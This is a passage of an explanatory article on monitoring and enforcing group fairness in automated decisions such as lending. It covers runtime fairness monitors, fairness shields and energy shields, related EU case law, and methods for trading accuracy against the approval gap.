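RTLola was faster than the two databases it was compared with, SQLite and RisingWave, the second of which specialises in live data. For a more complicated fairness condition, SQLite needed more than 100 seconds to process 500 applicants. That might be fast enough for a small lender, but not for a platform that makes millions of decisions a day.

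Writing an RTLola specification takes expertise, which Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, tried to make less necessary. FairMon, which they presented in September 2026, adds operators for conditional probabilities to the language and plots the results live. A demographic parity alarm now fits on one line:

`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

Here `a` means acceptance and `g` means membership of the group. A specification for COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shrank from 30 lines to 13.

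They also connected FairMon to a public EU database in which large online platforms must report their moderation decisions. In December 2025, Google's Play Store consistently automated more than 90% of its decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share fluctuated widely and often fell below 80%. It approached 100% at weekends, plausibly because the German-speaking moderators had those days off. The figures show unequal treatment by language, but not which users got worse decisions.

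At this scale, the data may take too long to load for the analysis to be worthwhile. Instagram alone reports about 5.5 million decisions a day, and downloading that many took 111 minutes. When FairMon requested only the 380,000 relevant records, the download took eight minutes.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on who would repay, and the lender may have to wait a long time to find out.

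Baumeister and colleagues showed the effect of this delay by replaying the COMPAS data in chronological order. COMPAS predicts whether someone will reoffend within two years, so the monitor could not count a false positive until two years had passed without a new offence. Once the first outcomes were complete, the monitor needed less than a month to establish that the error rates differed by more than ten points. Baumeister and colleagues consider the wait a minor drawback for a tool in long-term use. But courts would have kept using the scores during those two years, and a later alarm could not undo their decisions.

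If the lender's loans last a year, about 52,000 people will have applied before the first loans are due. The outcomes available before then would be misleading, because a borrower can default in the second month, but nobody has fully repaid until the last instalment. The early data therefore contain too many defaults, and the distortion will differ between groups if one group tends to default sooner. To avoid this, the lender should wait until every loan made in a given month has reached the same age before using that month's outcomes.

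The lender never observes other outcomes, because it has no repayment records for the people it refuses. This problem is called selective labels, and Cano and colleagues note that lending researchers usually assume it doesn't exist.

In the earlier batch, the lender approved 56 people from group A, of whom 48 repaid, and 38 from group B, of whom 24 repaid. Any number of the 44 people it refused in A and the 62 it refused in B might have repaid. Its true-positive rate is therefore between 48/(48 + 44) and 48/48 in A, or 52% to 100%, and between 24/(24 + 62) and 24/24 in B, or 28% to 100%. The rates could be equal, or either group could be at a large disadvantage. Collecting more data of the same kind would not narrow these ranges.

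Lending to a random sample of refused applicants would help the lender estimate each group's true-positive rate. Suppose it lends to 100 of them from each group, and 27 in A and 10 in B repay. Using ordinary 95% confidence intervals for these two shares, the true-positive rate is between about 75% and 85% in A and between about 71% and 91% in B. But 163 of the 200 borrowers would default, which costs the lender money and leaves those borrowers with debts they can't pay. The lender could reduce the harm by making the test loans small, but people may repay a $300 loan more reliably than a $3,000 one, so the results may not hold for larger loans.

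Many companies watch for changes in the input data instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry sources, describes such data drift as a common proxy for a model's performance when true outcomes are missing, but notes that drift doesn't always affect performance. A drift monitor would have alerted the lender to the rise in applicants with interrupted earnings after the employer closed, but it could not have shown whether the model was now refusing more people who would repay.

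### Simulating long-term effects

A monitor detects unfairness only after it has begun. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system before release to show how its decisions might gradually change the people it assesses.

A lending policy that satisfies demographic parity on the first day may fail to satisfy it later. Suppose group A has higher credit scores on average, and a lender approves extra applicants from group B to equalise the approval rates. If more of the borrowers in B then default, their scores fall. The lender uses those lower scores in its next decisions, so the gap in approval rates can return and grow.

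To use FairSense, a developer supplies a dataset of people, a decision policy, a fairness metric and a rule for how each decision changes the data. The program makes a round of decisions, updates the data and repeats this for a set number of rounds. Because the changes are partly random, it runs each combination of settings many times, until the average result is fairly stable. A regression then estimates which settings affect the result most.

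For lending, She and colleagues used American credit scores and tested 768 combinations of settings in 6,844 runs. The difference in approval rates between Black and white applicants grew by an average of 3.2 points from the start to the end of a run. In about 17% of the combinations, the average increase was at least ten points.

The choice of lending policy explained 77% of the variation. The policy that maximised the bank's profit increased the gap less than the one designed for equal opportunity. However, the analysis measured how far the gap rose above its starting level, so a policy that began with a large gap could still do well. It also measured the gap using demographic parity, which an equal-opportunity policy doesn't aim for.

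She and colleagues simulated two other systems:

| System | Measure of unfairness | At the start | At the end | Most influential setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the risk of opioid misuse | Difference in average score between men and women | 0.3% | 2.9% | Type of model |
| Predictions of where crime will happen | Difference between districts in how heavily police patrol them | 0.7% | 21.5% | Share of crimes discovered outside predicted hotspots |

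In the policing simulation, officers found more crime where the program sent them, and the program then sent them back. The size of this effect depends on rules the researchers chose, such as how many crimes the police discover elsewhere, so the figures are not forecasts for any real city. The simulation is more useful for deciding what to monitor. A police force could start by measuring how many crimes it misses outside the hotspots.

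### What practitioners monitor

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 77% said they monitored systems in use, but few monitored fairness. Fairness violations made up 8% of the problems respondents had encountered in running systems, compared with 38% for poor model performance. The 8% figure is hard to interpret because a team that doesn't measure fairness is unlikely to notice a violation.

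Fairness and bias accounted for 13% of the improvements respondents asked for, behind automatic setup (19%) and performance monitoring (18%). Respondents complained that monitors were hard to configure, especially the alert thresholds, and that false alarms led people to ignore warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. One respondent had trouble checking fairness across subgroups because some subgroups had too few true outcomes.

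Even a correct warning may not lead to a quick repair. About 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took at least three days, and sometimes more than a week. A lender with 1,000 applications a week would make over 400 decisions in three days.

The 77% figure may be too high for the industry as a whole. Naveed and colleagues recruited most of the participants through social media, and more than a third lived in Pakistan. They cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners that found most models in use were not monitored.

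Researchers have similar priorities. In their review of 136 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that fairness made up 3.3% of the stated goals of monitoring, while detecting a decline in model performance made up 18.8%. The review excluded large language models, so it doesn't cover systems like the lender's agent. Some survey respondents said they checked such systems by hand because they couldn't find suitable automatic tools.

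## Correcting decisions while a system runs

A monitor can show the lender that its approval gap has reached 11 points, but the next applicants get the same treatment until someone changes the system. A shield is a program that sits between the decision-maker and the applicant and can overwrite decisions to keep a metric within a target range. Because the shield doesn't change the model, a lender can use it even with a model it bought and can't inspect.

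### Counting interference

In *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024), the shield receives three facts about each applicant: the person's group, the model's recommended decision, and the cost of changing that decision. It also keeps counts of earlier applicants and approvals in each group. It receives no information about income or debts, so these affect the final decision only through the model's recommendation and the cost.

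Let rᵢ be the recommendation for applicant i, yᵢ the final decision and cᵢ the cost of changing it. Then

total cost = the sum of cᵢ over every applicant for whom yᵢ ≠ rᵢ

If every change carries a penalty of 1, the total penalty is the number of overwritten decisions. The lender could also set a high penalty for clear cases and a low one for borderline cases, which would steer the changes towards applicants the model is unsure about. Cano and colleagues describe this option, but their experiments use a constant penalty.

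The shield then has to minimize the expected total cost while keeping the gap between groups at or below a limit κ for every possible sequence of applicants.

With hindsight, the lender could work out the least interference needed to meet the five-point limit in one week. It approved 310 of 500 applicants from group A (62%) and 255 of 500 from group B (51%). Changing 30 refusals in group B to approvals would raise that group's rate to 57%, five points below group A's. No smaller number of changes would meet the limit, so the least interference is 30 decisions in 1,000, or 3%.

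Changing 30 approvals in group A to refusals would also meet the limit, and with constant costs it would count as equally good, even though 30 people would lose their loans. A lender that cares about the difference has to set the costs to reflect it. It should also count the changes separately for each group, as *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) does, because changing 3% of decisions overall could mean changing 6% in one group and none in the other.

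### A shield for a fixed number of applicants

A real shield must settle each application before the next one arrives. The simplest kind guarantees that the gap will be within the limit after a fixed number of applicants, called the horizon. Cano and colleagues compute this kind of shield with dynamic programming, working backwards from the horizon.

Let v be the lowest expected cost from a given point onwards. At the horizon, v is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. At any earlier point, v is the average, over everyone who might apply next, of the smaller of two numbers:

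- v after the shield keeps the recommendation;
- the cost of a change, plus v after the shield overwrites the recommendation.

Suppose the horizon is 20 applicants and the limit is 15 points, since a five-point limit makes little sense for so few people. After 18 applicants, the lender has approved 6 of 10 from group A and 4 of 8 from group B. The 19th applicant is from group B, and the model recommends refusal.

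If the shield keeps the refusal, the approval rates become 60% and 44%, and the last decision has to narrow the gap. An applicant from B must get a loan, because another refusal would widen the gap to 20 points. An applicant from A must be refused, because another approval would widen it to 19. Suppose the last applicant is equally likely to come from either group, and the model approves 62% of A and 51% of B. The shield will have to overwrite the model's recommendation if the model approves an applicant from A or refuses one from B, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.555.

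If the shield instead changes the 19th decision to an approval, it incurs a cost of 1 immediately. The rates become 60% and 56%, and the gap will stay within the limit whatever the last decision is, so there is no further cost. Keeping the refusal has a lower expected cost, 0.555, so the shield keeps it and waits to see whether the last decision needs changing.

This calculation is practical because the order of past decisions doesn't matter. For demographic parity, the shield only has to track four counts: applicants and approvals in each group. For 20 applicants from two groups, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of group and decision, but only 1,771 possible sets of final counts. Preparing a shield for 100 applicants took about one second and 30 megabytes of memory, but time and memory can grow with the fourth power of the horizon. At that rate, a single shield for the lender's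 1,000 weekly applicants would take nearly three hours and 300 gigabytes, so the lender might prefer to shield batches of 100.

The guarantee covers every run, whereas most methods of training or correcting a model make it fair only on average. It also holds if the lender misestimates who will apply or what the model will recommend. A bad estimate only makes the shield interfere more than necessary. In the experiments, the shields were built as if the model were equally likely to recommend either decision.

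Such a strict guarantee can require extreme behaviour. Suppose the limit is below one point, the horizon is 100, and the first 99 applicants all come from group A. If the last one comes from group B, that group's approval rate will be either 0% or 100%. To stay within the limit, the shield must have approved all 99 earlier applicants or refused them all. Such sequences are very unlikely, but a guarantee for every sequence must cover them too.

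Enforcing equal opportunity with a shield also requires finding out, soon after each decision, whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender learns this too late or not at all, so in live lending a shield could enforce demographic parity but not equal opportunity.

### How much accuracy the shields cost

Cano and colleagues tested these shields on four public datasets: Adult (data on people's incomes), COMPAS, German Credit and Bank Marketing. They trained one ordinary model and four models with built-in fairness methods, and set limits of 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Each simulated run covered 100 people for demographic parity or 75 for equal opportunity.

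Without a shield, the models broke the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, but with one they never did. Most shielded runs ended well below the limit, which suggests that the shields often changed more decisions than turned out to be necessary.

The effect on accuracy varied widely. With a ten-point limit on demographic parity, the average loss was 6.5–8.7% for age groups in the Bank Marketing data and at most 3.5% in the other comparisons. For equal opportunity between men and women in German Credit, the loss was 52–54%. A model that had been right about three-quarters of applicants would then be wrong about most of them. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) reports that relaxing the limit to 20 points reduced this loss to 25–27%, which is still far too much for a lender.

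The choice of dataset affected the loss much more than the choice of training method, but models trained to be fair tended to need fewer changes. A lender can therefore reduce a shield's interference by improving the model behind it. Cano Córdoba also found that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of overwritten decisions, which supports using that number as a proxy for lost accuracy, at least on these data.

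### Keeping the gap within a limit period after period

A lender keeps processing applications after the first 100. Its regulator might check the gap across all applicants to date every quarter, so that gap has to be within the limit at the end of each quarter.

The obvious solution is to restart the same shield each time, but fair periods can add up to an unfair total:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
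|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 16 of 80 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 0 points |
| Second period | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 0 points |
| Both periods | 32 of 100 (32%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 36 points |

Most of group A applied when the lender was refusing nearly everyone. Cano and colleagues prove that restarting is safe if both groups have the same number of applicants in every period, but that hardly ever happens.

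The second method keeps each group's approval rate inside a fixed band, such as 50–55%, in every period. Each group's overall rate then also falls inside the band, so the groups' overall rates can't differ by more than five points. A band this wide requires at least 20 applicants from each group per period. The lender must also approve about half of all applicants, however risky they become.

The third method, the dynamic shield, recalculates at the start of each period using all the counts so far. Its guarantee can fail if one group has had so few applicants that a single decision moves that group's approval rate too far. The fixed-band and dynamic shields both stop intervening for the rest of a period once their conditions can no longer be met.

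Cano and colleagues simulated ten periods of 50 people, 20 times for each setting. These are the results for demographic parity, with the accuracy losses for a ten-point limit:

| Shield | Runs that met its conditions | Runs that stayed fair | Average accuracy loss, by dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted each period | 0% | 96% | 2.0–8.5% |
| Fixed band | 44% | 83% | 6.0–11.9% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 0.5–2.1% |

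The restarted shield worked well in practice even though its guarantee never applied. The dynamic shield was the most reliable and the least costly because it could account for what had already happened. For equal opportunity, it also kept every run fair, although its conditions held only half the time. The fixed-band shield kept only 56% of runs fair.

Recalculating takes time, which would be a problem for online advertising, where decisions must be almost instant. A lender with typical waits of an hour has ample time to recalculate.

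### Energy shields

These shields tend to do nothing for a while and then force one decision after another. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, June 2026) proposes a gentler kind that overwrites decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the record becomes less fair.

The paper begins with a system that repeatedly chooses between two sides. Suppose the lender always has one borderline application from each group waiting for the human reviewer, and software chooses which goes first. The software should choose group A half the time. If xᵢ is 1 when A goes first and 0 when B does, the running average μ is A's share of the choices so far.

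The lender sets two target ranges for that average. The running target is the range it will tolerate in the short term, such as 40–60%. This target applies only after an initial period, because a few early choices could easily produce an extreme average. The limit target is the range where the lender wants the average to settle in the long run, such as 49–51%.

An energy function ζ turns the running average into a probability. It is shaped like a bowl, with its lowest point, zero, at a value called the pivot. One example with its pivot at 0.5 is

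ζ(x) = 3(x − 0.5)²

When the average is above the pivot, the shield keeps every choice of B and flips a choice of A with probability ζ(μ). That probability is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 at an average of 0.6, and 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 at 0.9. Below the pivot, the shield keeps every choice of A and flips a choice of B with probability ζ(μ).

Suppose the software chooses A 70% of the time. After the shield's flips, A's chance of going first is 0.7 × (1 − ζ(μ)). The average stops drifting when it equals that chance:

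μ = 0.7 × (1 − 3(μ − 0.5)²)

The solution is about 0.652. At that point, the shield flips 6.9% of the choices of A, or 4.8% of all choices. The average never reaches 0.5 because the energy there is zero, so nothing would counteract the software's preference. The average also stays outside the running target of 40–60%, so this function is too weak for the lender's purpose.

A steeper function, meaning one that is at least as high everywhere, flips more choices at any given average and so pulls the average closer to the pivot:

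| Energy function | A's share settles at | Choices flipped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 0% |
| (x − 0.5)² | 67.8% | 2.2% |
| 3(x − 0.5)² | 65.2% | 4.8% |
| 1 − e^(−128(x − 0.5)²) | 54.4% | 15.6% |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 70%. Cano and colleagues prove that this relationship is general. If the decision-maker's own rate is p and the average settles at μ*, the long-run share of flipped decisions is |p − μ*|. Each percentage point of improvement therefore requires flipping one decision in a hundred, whichever function the lender chooses. The function only determines where the average settles. For it to settle at exactly 50%, the lender would have to flip 20% of all decisions, using a function whose pivot is below 0.5.

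Steepness also reduces the risk of leaving the running target along the way. The lender can therefore search for the least steep function that meets both targets, which is how Cano and colleagues construct their shields. Their general formula limits the probability that the average is outside the target after t decisions. If L and U are the ends of the target, this probability is at most

e^(−t(L − μ*)²/32) + e^(−t(U − μ*)²/32)

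For a process that settles at 0.5 with a target of 0.4 to 0.6, the formula's estimate of the risk falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The formula also assumes that the decision-maker's own rate is already inside the running target, and a rate of 70% is outside it. Because the formula is so cautious, it is used only for the later decisions, and the risk for the early ones is calculated exactly.

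If the lender doesn't know the software's preference in advance, the shield can estimate it from past choices and still reach the long-run target. If the preference keeps changing, the average may never settle, but it stays within bounds. With 3(x − 0.5)², A's long-run share could not exceed 77%, even if the software chose A every time.

### An energy shield for the approval gap

The shield tracks the gap in approval rates between the two groups. When group A has the higher rate, the unwanted decisions are approvals in A and refusals in B, and the shield flips either kind with the same probability.

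To bring the lender's gap from 11 points down to five, that probability has to settle at

(0.11 − 0.05) / (1 + 0.11) = 0.054

In a typical week, the shield would turn about 17 of the 310 approvals in group A into refusals and about 13 of the 245 refusals in group B into approvals. The total is 30, the same as the minimum with hindsight.

Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two of the earlier shields on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit data, processing 500 people at a time. The earlier shields had a limit of 15 points. The energy shields had a running target of 15 points and a limit target of 7.5 points.

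| Shield | Average gap after 500 people | Average number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Restarted each period | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shields achieved the smallest average gap, but the comparison slightly favours them because only they were designed to push the gap below 15 points. The dynamic shield met its limit with a quarter as many changes. It would suit a lender that only has to satisfy a fixed limit, while an energy shield would suit one that wants the gap to keep shrinking. For an ordinary model and gender groups in German Credit, the energy shield did worse than the dynamic shield. It made fewer than one change per run on average and ended with a gap of 9.5 points, compared with 7.5 for the dynamic shield.

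### Identical applicants, different answers

In the example with 20 applicants, the shield let the 19th refusal stand. The last applicant would then get a loan if she belonged to group B and be refused if she belonged to group A, regardless of her finances. If the shield had overwritten the 19th refusal, she would have got whatever the model recommended. Two people with identical applications can therefore get different decisions because of who applied before them.

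This conflicts directly with individual fairness, which requires that two people's treatment differ no more than the people themselves do. Some versions are more lenient and multiply the permitted difference by a constant K, as in the formula in *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021). But even these versions require identical applicants to be treated the same, because the permitted difference between them is zero whatever the value of K.

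Other methods that enforce group shares as people arrive have the same problem. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) considers a system that fills each group's share with the first members to appear. The system satisfies demographic parity but clearly violates individual fairness. *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) reports that its method sometimes turns away early arrivals to keep places for later ones, which violates first come, first served.

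Requiring a system to treat similar people identically forever can lock in early mistakes. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, imagine a bank that enters a new market without knowing whether younger or older borrowers are more likely to default. If it must treat similar people alike at all times, its first decision about an 18-year-old applies to every later 18-year-old, and the losses from a bad guess keep growing. They propose a weaker rule, fairness in hindsight, under which nobody may be treated worse than similar people who came earlier. The bank can then start with small loans and increase them as it learns. This resembles legal precedent, where a ruling affects later cases but seldom reopens earlier ones.

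The lender's shield breaks even this weaker rule. On Monday, when group B is behind, the shield may change an applicant's refusal to an approval. If the gap has closed by Thursday, an identical applicant from the same group is refused. To follow Monday's decision as a precedent, the lender would have to approve everyone like that applicant from then on, even after the gap had closed.

An energy shield resolves part of the objection. Once the gap settles, the probability of a flip settles too, so identical members of group A face the same 5.4% risk of losing an approval in March as in September. The influence of earlier applicants fades, but someone in group B with the same application still faces no such risk.

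### The law on preferences between groups

That remaining difference is also the main legal problem. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) examines when EU law would treat a fairness correction as positive action, meaning a measure that helps a disadvantaged group overcome the effects of past discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about measures that resemble quotas. A preference may only break a tie between equally qualified people, and it can't be automatic. It must also have a saving clause, which allows someone outside the favoured group to be chosen because of their individual circumstances.

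In *Kalanke*, an employer broke a tie between a man and a woman by choosing the woman, because women were under-represented at that pay level. The court ruled against the employer because its rule gave women unconditional priority. In *Marschall*, the court accepted a similar policy that had a saving clause. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a policy that allowed a university to hire a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

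Weerts and colleagues conclude that using different cut-offs for different groups would probably fail these tests. A shield that automatically overwrites decisions based on group membership seems at least as likely to fail. The court's decisions on positive action have focused on gender equality, mostly in employment, so it is less certain how they apply to loans.

They reply that many corrections aren't positive action. If the lender's data understate how reliably group B repays, or its model is less accurate for that group, a correction only stops the lender from discriminating. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights took this view when the developers of the dating app Breeze asked whether they could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute found that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

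This reply is less convincing for a shield than for better data or a better model, because a shield narrows the gap whatever its cause. If group B's applicants are more likely to default, the shield will approve some of them over safer applicants from group A. Weerts and colleagues themselves warn that equalising approval rates without evidence about the source of a bias can overcorrect and become positive action. The lender would therefore need evidence that its data or model was biased, and with that evidence it might do better to change the model than to correct its decisions.

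In the United States, a shield that changes a loan decision because of the applicant's race or sex looks still harder to defend, because lenders there can no longer use race or sex even to define who qualifies for special credit programmes.

### Limiting the harm to individuals

The lender could let the shield change only near-ties. Weerts and colleagues suggest treating two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and giving preference only within that range. Setting a smaller penalty for changing borderline decisions would also make the shield favour changing near-ties. But neither approach fits an absolute guarantee, because meeting the limit may sometimes require changing a clear case.

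A shield could also leave the final decision to a person. Cano Córdoba proposes using one to correct the model's recommendation before a human expert sees it. The expert could then consider individual circumstances, as a saving clause requires, but would have to be willing to overrule the shield. The EU's rules on automated decisions might still apply. In a case about the credit-scoring company Schufa, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if it plays an important role in whether a bank grants a loan.

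The hardest cases to justify are the 17 people in group A who lose an approval each week. Nothing in their finances explains the refusal, so the only honest reason the lender could give in the letter is the state of the approval gap. The lender could avoid this by letting the shield change refusals but never approvals. The shield would then have to approve about 30 extra people from group B each week instead of 13. It would change the same number of decisions, but the lender would make 30 more loans than the model recommended, all to people it rated too risky.

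Such a shield could still guarantee the limit, since approving everyone always gives a gap of zero, but it would have to act earlier. In the example with 20 applicants, it could not let the 19th refusal stand, because if the last applicant were from group A and the model approved them, the shield could not reverse that approval. It would have to approve the 19th applicant, at a guaranteed cost of 1 instead of an expected cost of 0.555.

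## Changing the balance with weights, limits and adjustable models

A shield overwrites individual decisions and leaves the model unchanged. The lender can instead adjust or replace the model, so that the same rule applies to everyone until the next change. The lender then has to choose among the available settings.

### Weights and limits

Suppose tests of the screening model give these results at three settings:

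| Setting | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Q | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| R | 0.85 | 0.05 |

No setting dominates another, because a narrower gap always comes with lower accuracy. All three are therefore on the Pareto front.

One standard way to choose is a weighted sum. The lender picks a weight λ for the gap and takes the setting with the highest value of accuracy − λ × gap:

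P: 0.90 − 0.20λ

Q: 0.86 − 0.12λ

R: 0.85 − 0.05λ

Q beats P only if 0.08λ > 0.04, or λ > 0.5. Q beats R only if 0.07λ < 0.01, or λ < about 0.14. No weight meets both conditions, so the lender never gets Q. The lender gets P with weights below 1/3 and R with weights above 1/3. Moving the weight from 0.33 to 0.34 lowers accuracy by five points and narrows the gap by 15 points.

On a graph of accuracy against the gap, Q lies below the straight line from P to R. At a gap of 0.12, the line is at an accuracy of 0.873, and Q is at 0.86. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) explains that a weighted sum can't find options below such a line, whatever the weights. It also points out that almost all methods that build fairness into training use a weighted sum, because they minimise error plus a multiple of unfairness.

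The other standard method is to set a limit on the gap and choose the most accurate setting that meets it. A limit of 0.12 rules out P, and Q is more accurate than R, so the lender gets Q. One drawback is that how far a gap falls below the limit doesn't affect the choice. The lender gets Q even though R would cut the gap by more than half and lower accuracy by one point. Another drawback is that there may be no setting that meets the limit, as would happen at 0.04, so the lender has to decide in advance what to do in that case.

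Wei and Niethammer recommend a third method, Chebyshev scalarisation, which uses weights but can still find Q. It measures how far each setting falls short of the best available value on each metric, multiplies each shortfall by the metric's weight, and selects the setting whose larger weighted shortfall is smallest. On a scale from 0 for the best of the three settings to 1 for the worst, Q's shortfall is 0.8 in accuracy and 0.47 in the gap. P and R each have a shortfall of 0 on one metric and 1 on the other. With equal weights of 0.5, the larger weighted shortfall is 0.4 for Q and 0.5 for P and R, so the method selects Q.

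The lender could also do better than Q by choosing randomly between P and R for each applicant. If it used P for 7 of every 15 applicants and R for the other 8, its average accuracy would be 0.873 and the gap would be 0.12, provided that both settings favour the same group. But identical applicants could get different answers by chance.

### One training run, many settings

Changing the weight on fairness usually means training a new model. *You Only Debias Once* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that a developer trains once and can then adjust with a single number, α. At α = 0 the network favours accuracy, and at α = 1 it favours fairness.

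The method keeps two complete sets of the network's parameters, the numbers that it learns in training. Call them ω₁ and ω₂. Both start from random values, and training repeats four steps for each small batch of past cases:

1. The program draws α at random between 0 and 1.
2. It mixes the two sets into one: θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂.
3. It runs the network with the parameters θ and calculates the prediction error plus α times the gap between groups.
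4. It adjusts both sets to reduce that total, changing ω₁ in proportion to 1 − α and ω₂ in proportion to α.

As α rises from near 0 to near 1, the gap goes from hardly counting to counting fully, and most of the adjustment shifts from ω₁ to ω₂. An extra term in the total keeps the two sets from becoming alike. The mixtures in between also work because the program was trained on them. Han and colleagues tried training two networks separately and mixing them afterwards, but an even mixture had a high error rate.

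Once the network is in use, the operator chooses α, the software mixes the two sets in that proportion, and the network assesses applications with the result. Choosing α does not directly limit the gap, so to meet its five-point limit, the lender would have to measure the gap at many values of α on recent applications and use the lowest value that complies.

Han and colleagues compared one adjustable network with 20 networks that they trained separately, each with a different weight on fairness. They present the comparison as curves of error against the gap:

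| Dataset | Prediction | Adjustable network compared with 20 separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult | Income above $50,000 | Similar; some settings also beat a network trained only for accuracy on both measures |
| KDD Census | Income above $50,000 | Similar; some settings also beat a network trained only for accuracy on both measures |
| ACS Income | Income above $50,000 | Similar |
| ACS Employment | Whether someone has a job | Similar |
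| CelebA | Whether a face in a photograph is "attractive" or smiling | Similar, with a smoother curve |

On a sixth dataset, of toxic online comments, raising α also narrowed the gap and increased the error rate. Training the adjustable network took 36% longer on average than training one ordinary network, and it needs twice the memory. On the employment data, the adjustable network took 4.25 seconds to train and an ordinary one took 3.53 seconds, so training 100 ordinary networks would take nearly six minutes.

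These savings matter more for large networks than for a small lender's model. The method may also miss options like Q, because it minimises a weighted sum. Another weakness is that it narrows the gap in average scores, which can differ from the gap in approvals. For example, if everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.9 and the other half 0.2, the averages are equal. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the lender would approve all of group A and only half of group B.

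### Making the setting a limit

*Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) presents a method that maximises accuracy while keeping the gap in approval rates at or below a limit δ, which the operator sets and can change after training.

The program uses separate cut-offs for the two groups. If the groups are the same size, the lender approves people whose estimated chance of repaying is above 0.5 + t in group A or above 0.5 − t in group B. With t = 0 the cut-offs are equal. The program then searches for the value of t closest to zero that brings the gap within δ. This is much faster than retraining.

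Earlier methods did this too. Sakata and Fukuchi added a way of training the model so that more scores lie close to the cut-offs that would make the gap zero. They proved that such a model regains more accuracy when the operator relaxes the limit. To compare methods, they measured the area of the graph of accuracy against the gap that each method's options cover, where a larger area is better:

| Method | Adjustable after training | CelebA | UTKFace | Adult | COMPAS |
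|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakata and Fukuchi | Yes | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| FairBayes (separate cut-offs, ordinary training) | Yes | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| YOTO (one network that takes the setting as an input) | Yes | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| FairBiNN | No | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| EPO | No | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

Sakata and Fukuchi's method did best among the adjustable ones, although its lead over FairBayes on the Adult data was much smaller than the variation between runs. FairBiNN, which needs a new model for each setting, did better than their method on two datasets. They didn't test Han and colleagues' method.

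Both papers argue that adjusting cut-offs on an ordinary model is inefficient, but Cruz and Hardt's comparison favoured it. The lender should therefore try separate cut-offs on its existing model before paying for a new one. Separate cut-offs use each applicant's group in the decision, while Han and colleagues' network needs group labels only for training, so the law on group preferences may matter more than a point or two of accuracy. Sakata and Fukuchi's method handles only two groups and doesn't yet cover equalised odds.

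### Adapting the inputs to a fixed model

A lender that bought its model may be unable to retrain it or change its parameters. *AdapFair* (Huang, Tang and Chang, 2024) leaves the model unchanged and uses a small program to alter each application slightly before the model scores it.

That program learns its alterations by minimising

λ × prediction error + (1 − λ) × distance between the groups' scores

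The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one group's distribution of scores into the other's. If it is zero, the groups have equal approval rates at every cut-off, which avoids the problem with average scores. The alterations are reversible, so they don't destroy information in the application. The lender can use a separate program for each group, or one for everybody if it doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to.

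If applicants or rules change, the lender retrains only this program. Huang and colleagues tested three such situations.

The AdapFair paper tested a change in the data by applying a model trained on men's health records to women's, and an income model from Michigan to Alabama. The method kept the gaps small with little loss of accuracy. Three rival methods did worse, but they had learned only from the original population and couldn't adapt without retraining the model. Adjusting the model's outputs worked moderately well on the health data and failed in Alabama, where the original model's predictions had become too poor to correct.

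One test of AdapFair involved a change in the fairness criterion. It started with a model of crime in American communities that a developer had trained to equalise error rates, but which still had a gap of about 30 points by demographic parity. AdapFair greatly reduced this gap without retraining the model.

They also applied AdapFair to DenseNet-201, an image model with 20 million parameters, which had to recognise a skin disease in photographs:

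| Groups compared | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | 17.1 points | 4.7 points | 74.8% |
| Age | 31.0 points | 3.5 points | 66.0% |
| Sex | 11.7 points | 6.2 points | 75.9% |

The original accuracy was 74.9%, so narrowing the gap by skin tone barely lowered it, but narrowing the gap by age lowered it by nearly nine points. Equal rates of diagnosis may also be the wrong aim if a disease is more common in older people.

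Three things limit AdapFair's use in lending. The method needs the model's gradients, which show how its score would change with each input, even though Huang and colleagues call the model a "black box". A supplier that returns only a score doesn't provide them. Training the program also requires known outcomes, and the lender may wait a year for repayments from its new kind of applicant. Finally, the model scores an altered version of the application. If the program changes eight months of employment to eleven and the applicant is refused, the lender has to explain a decision based partly on a figure the applicant never gave.

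### Loops that switch between models

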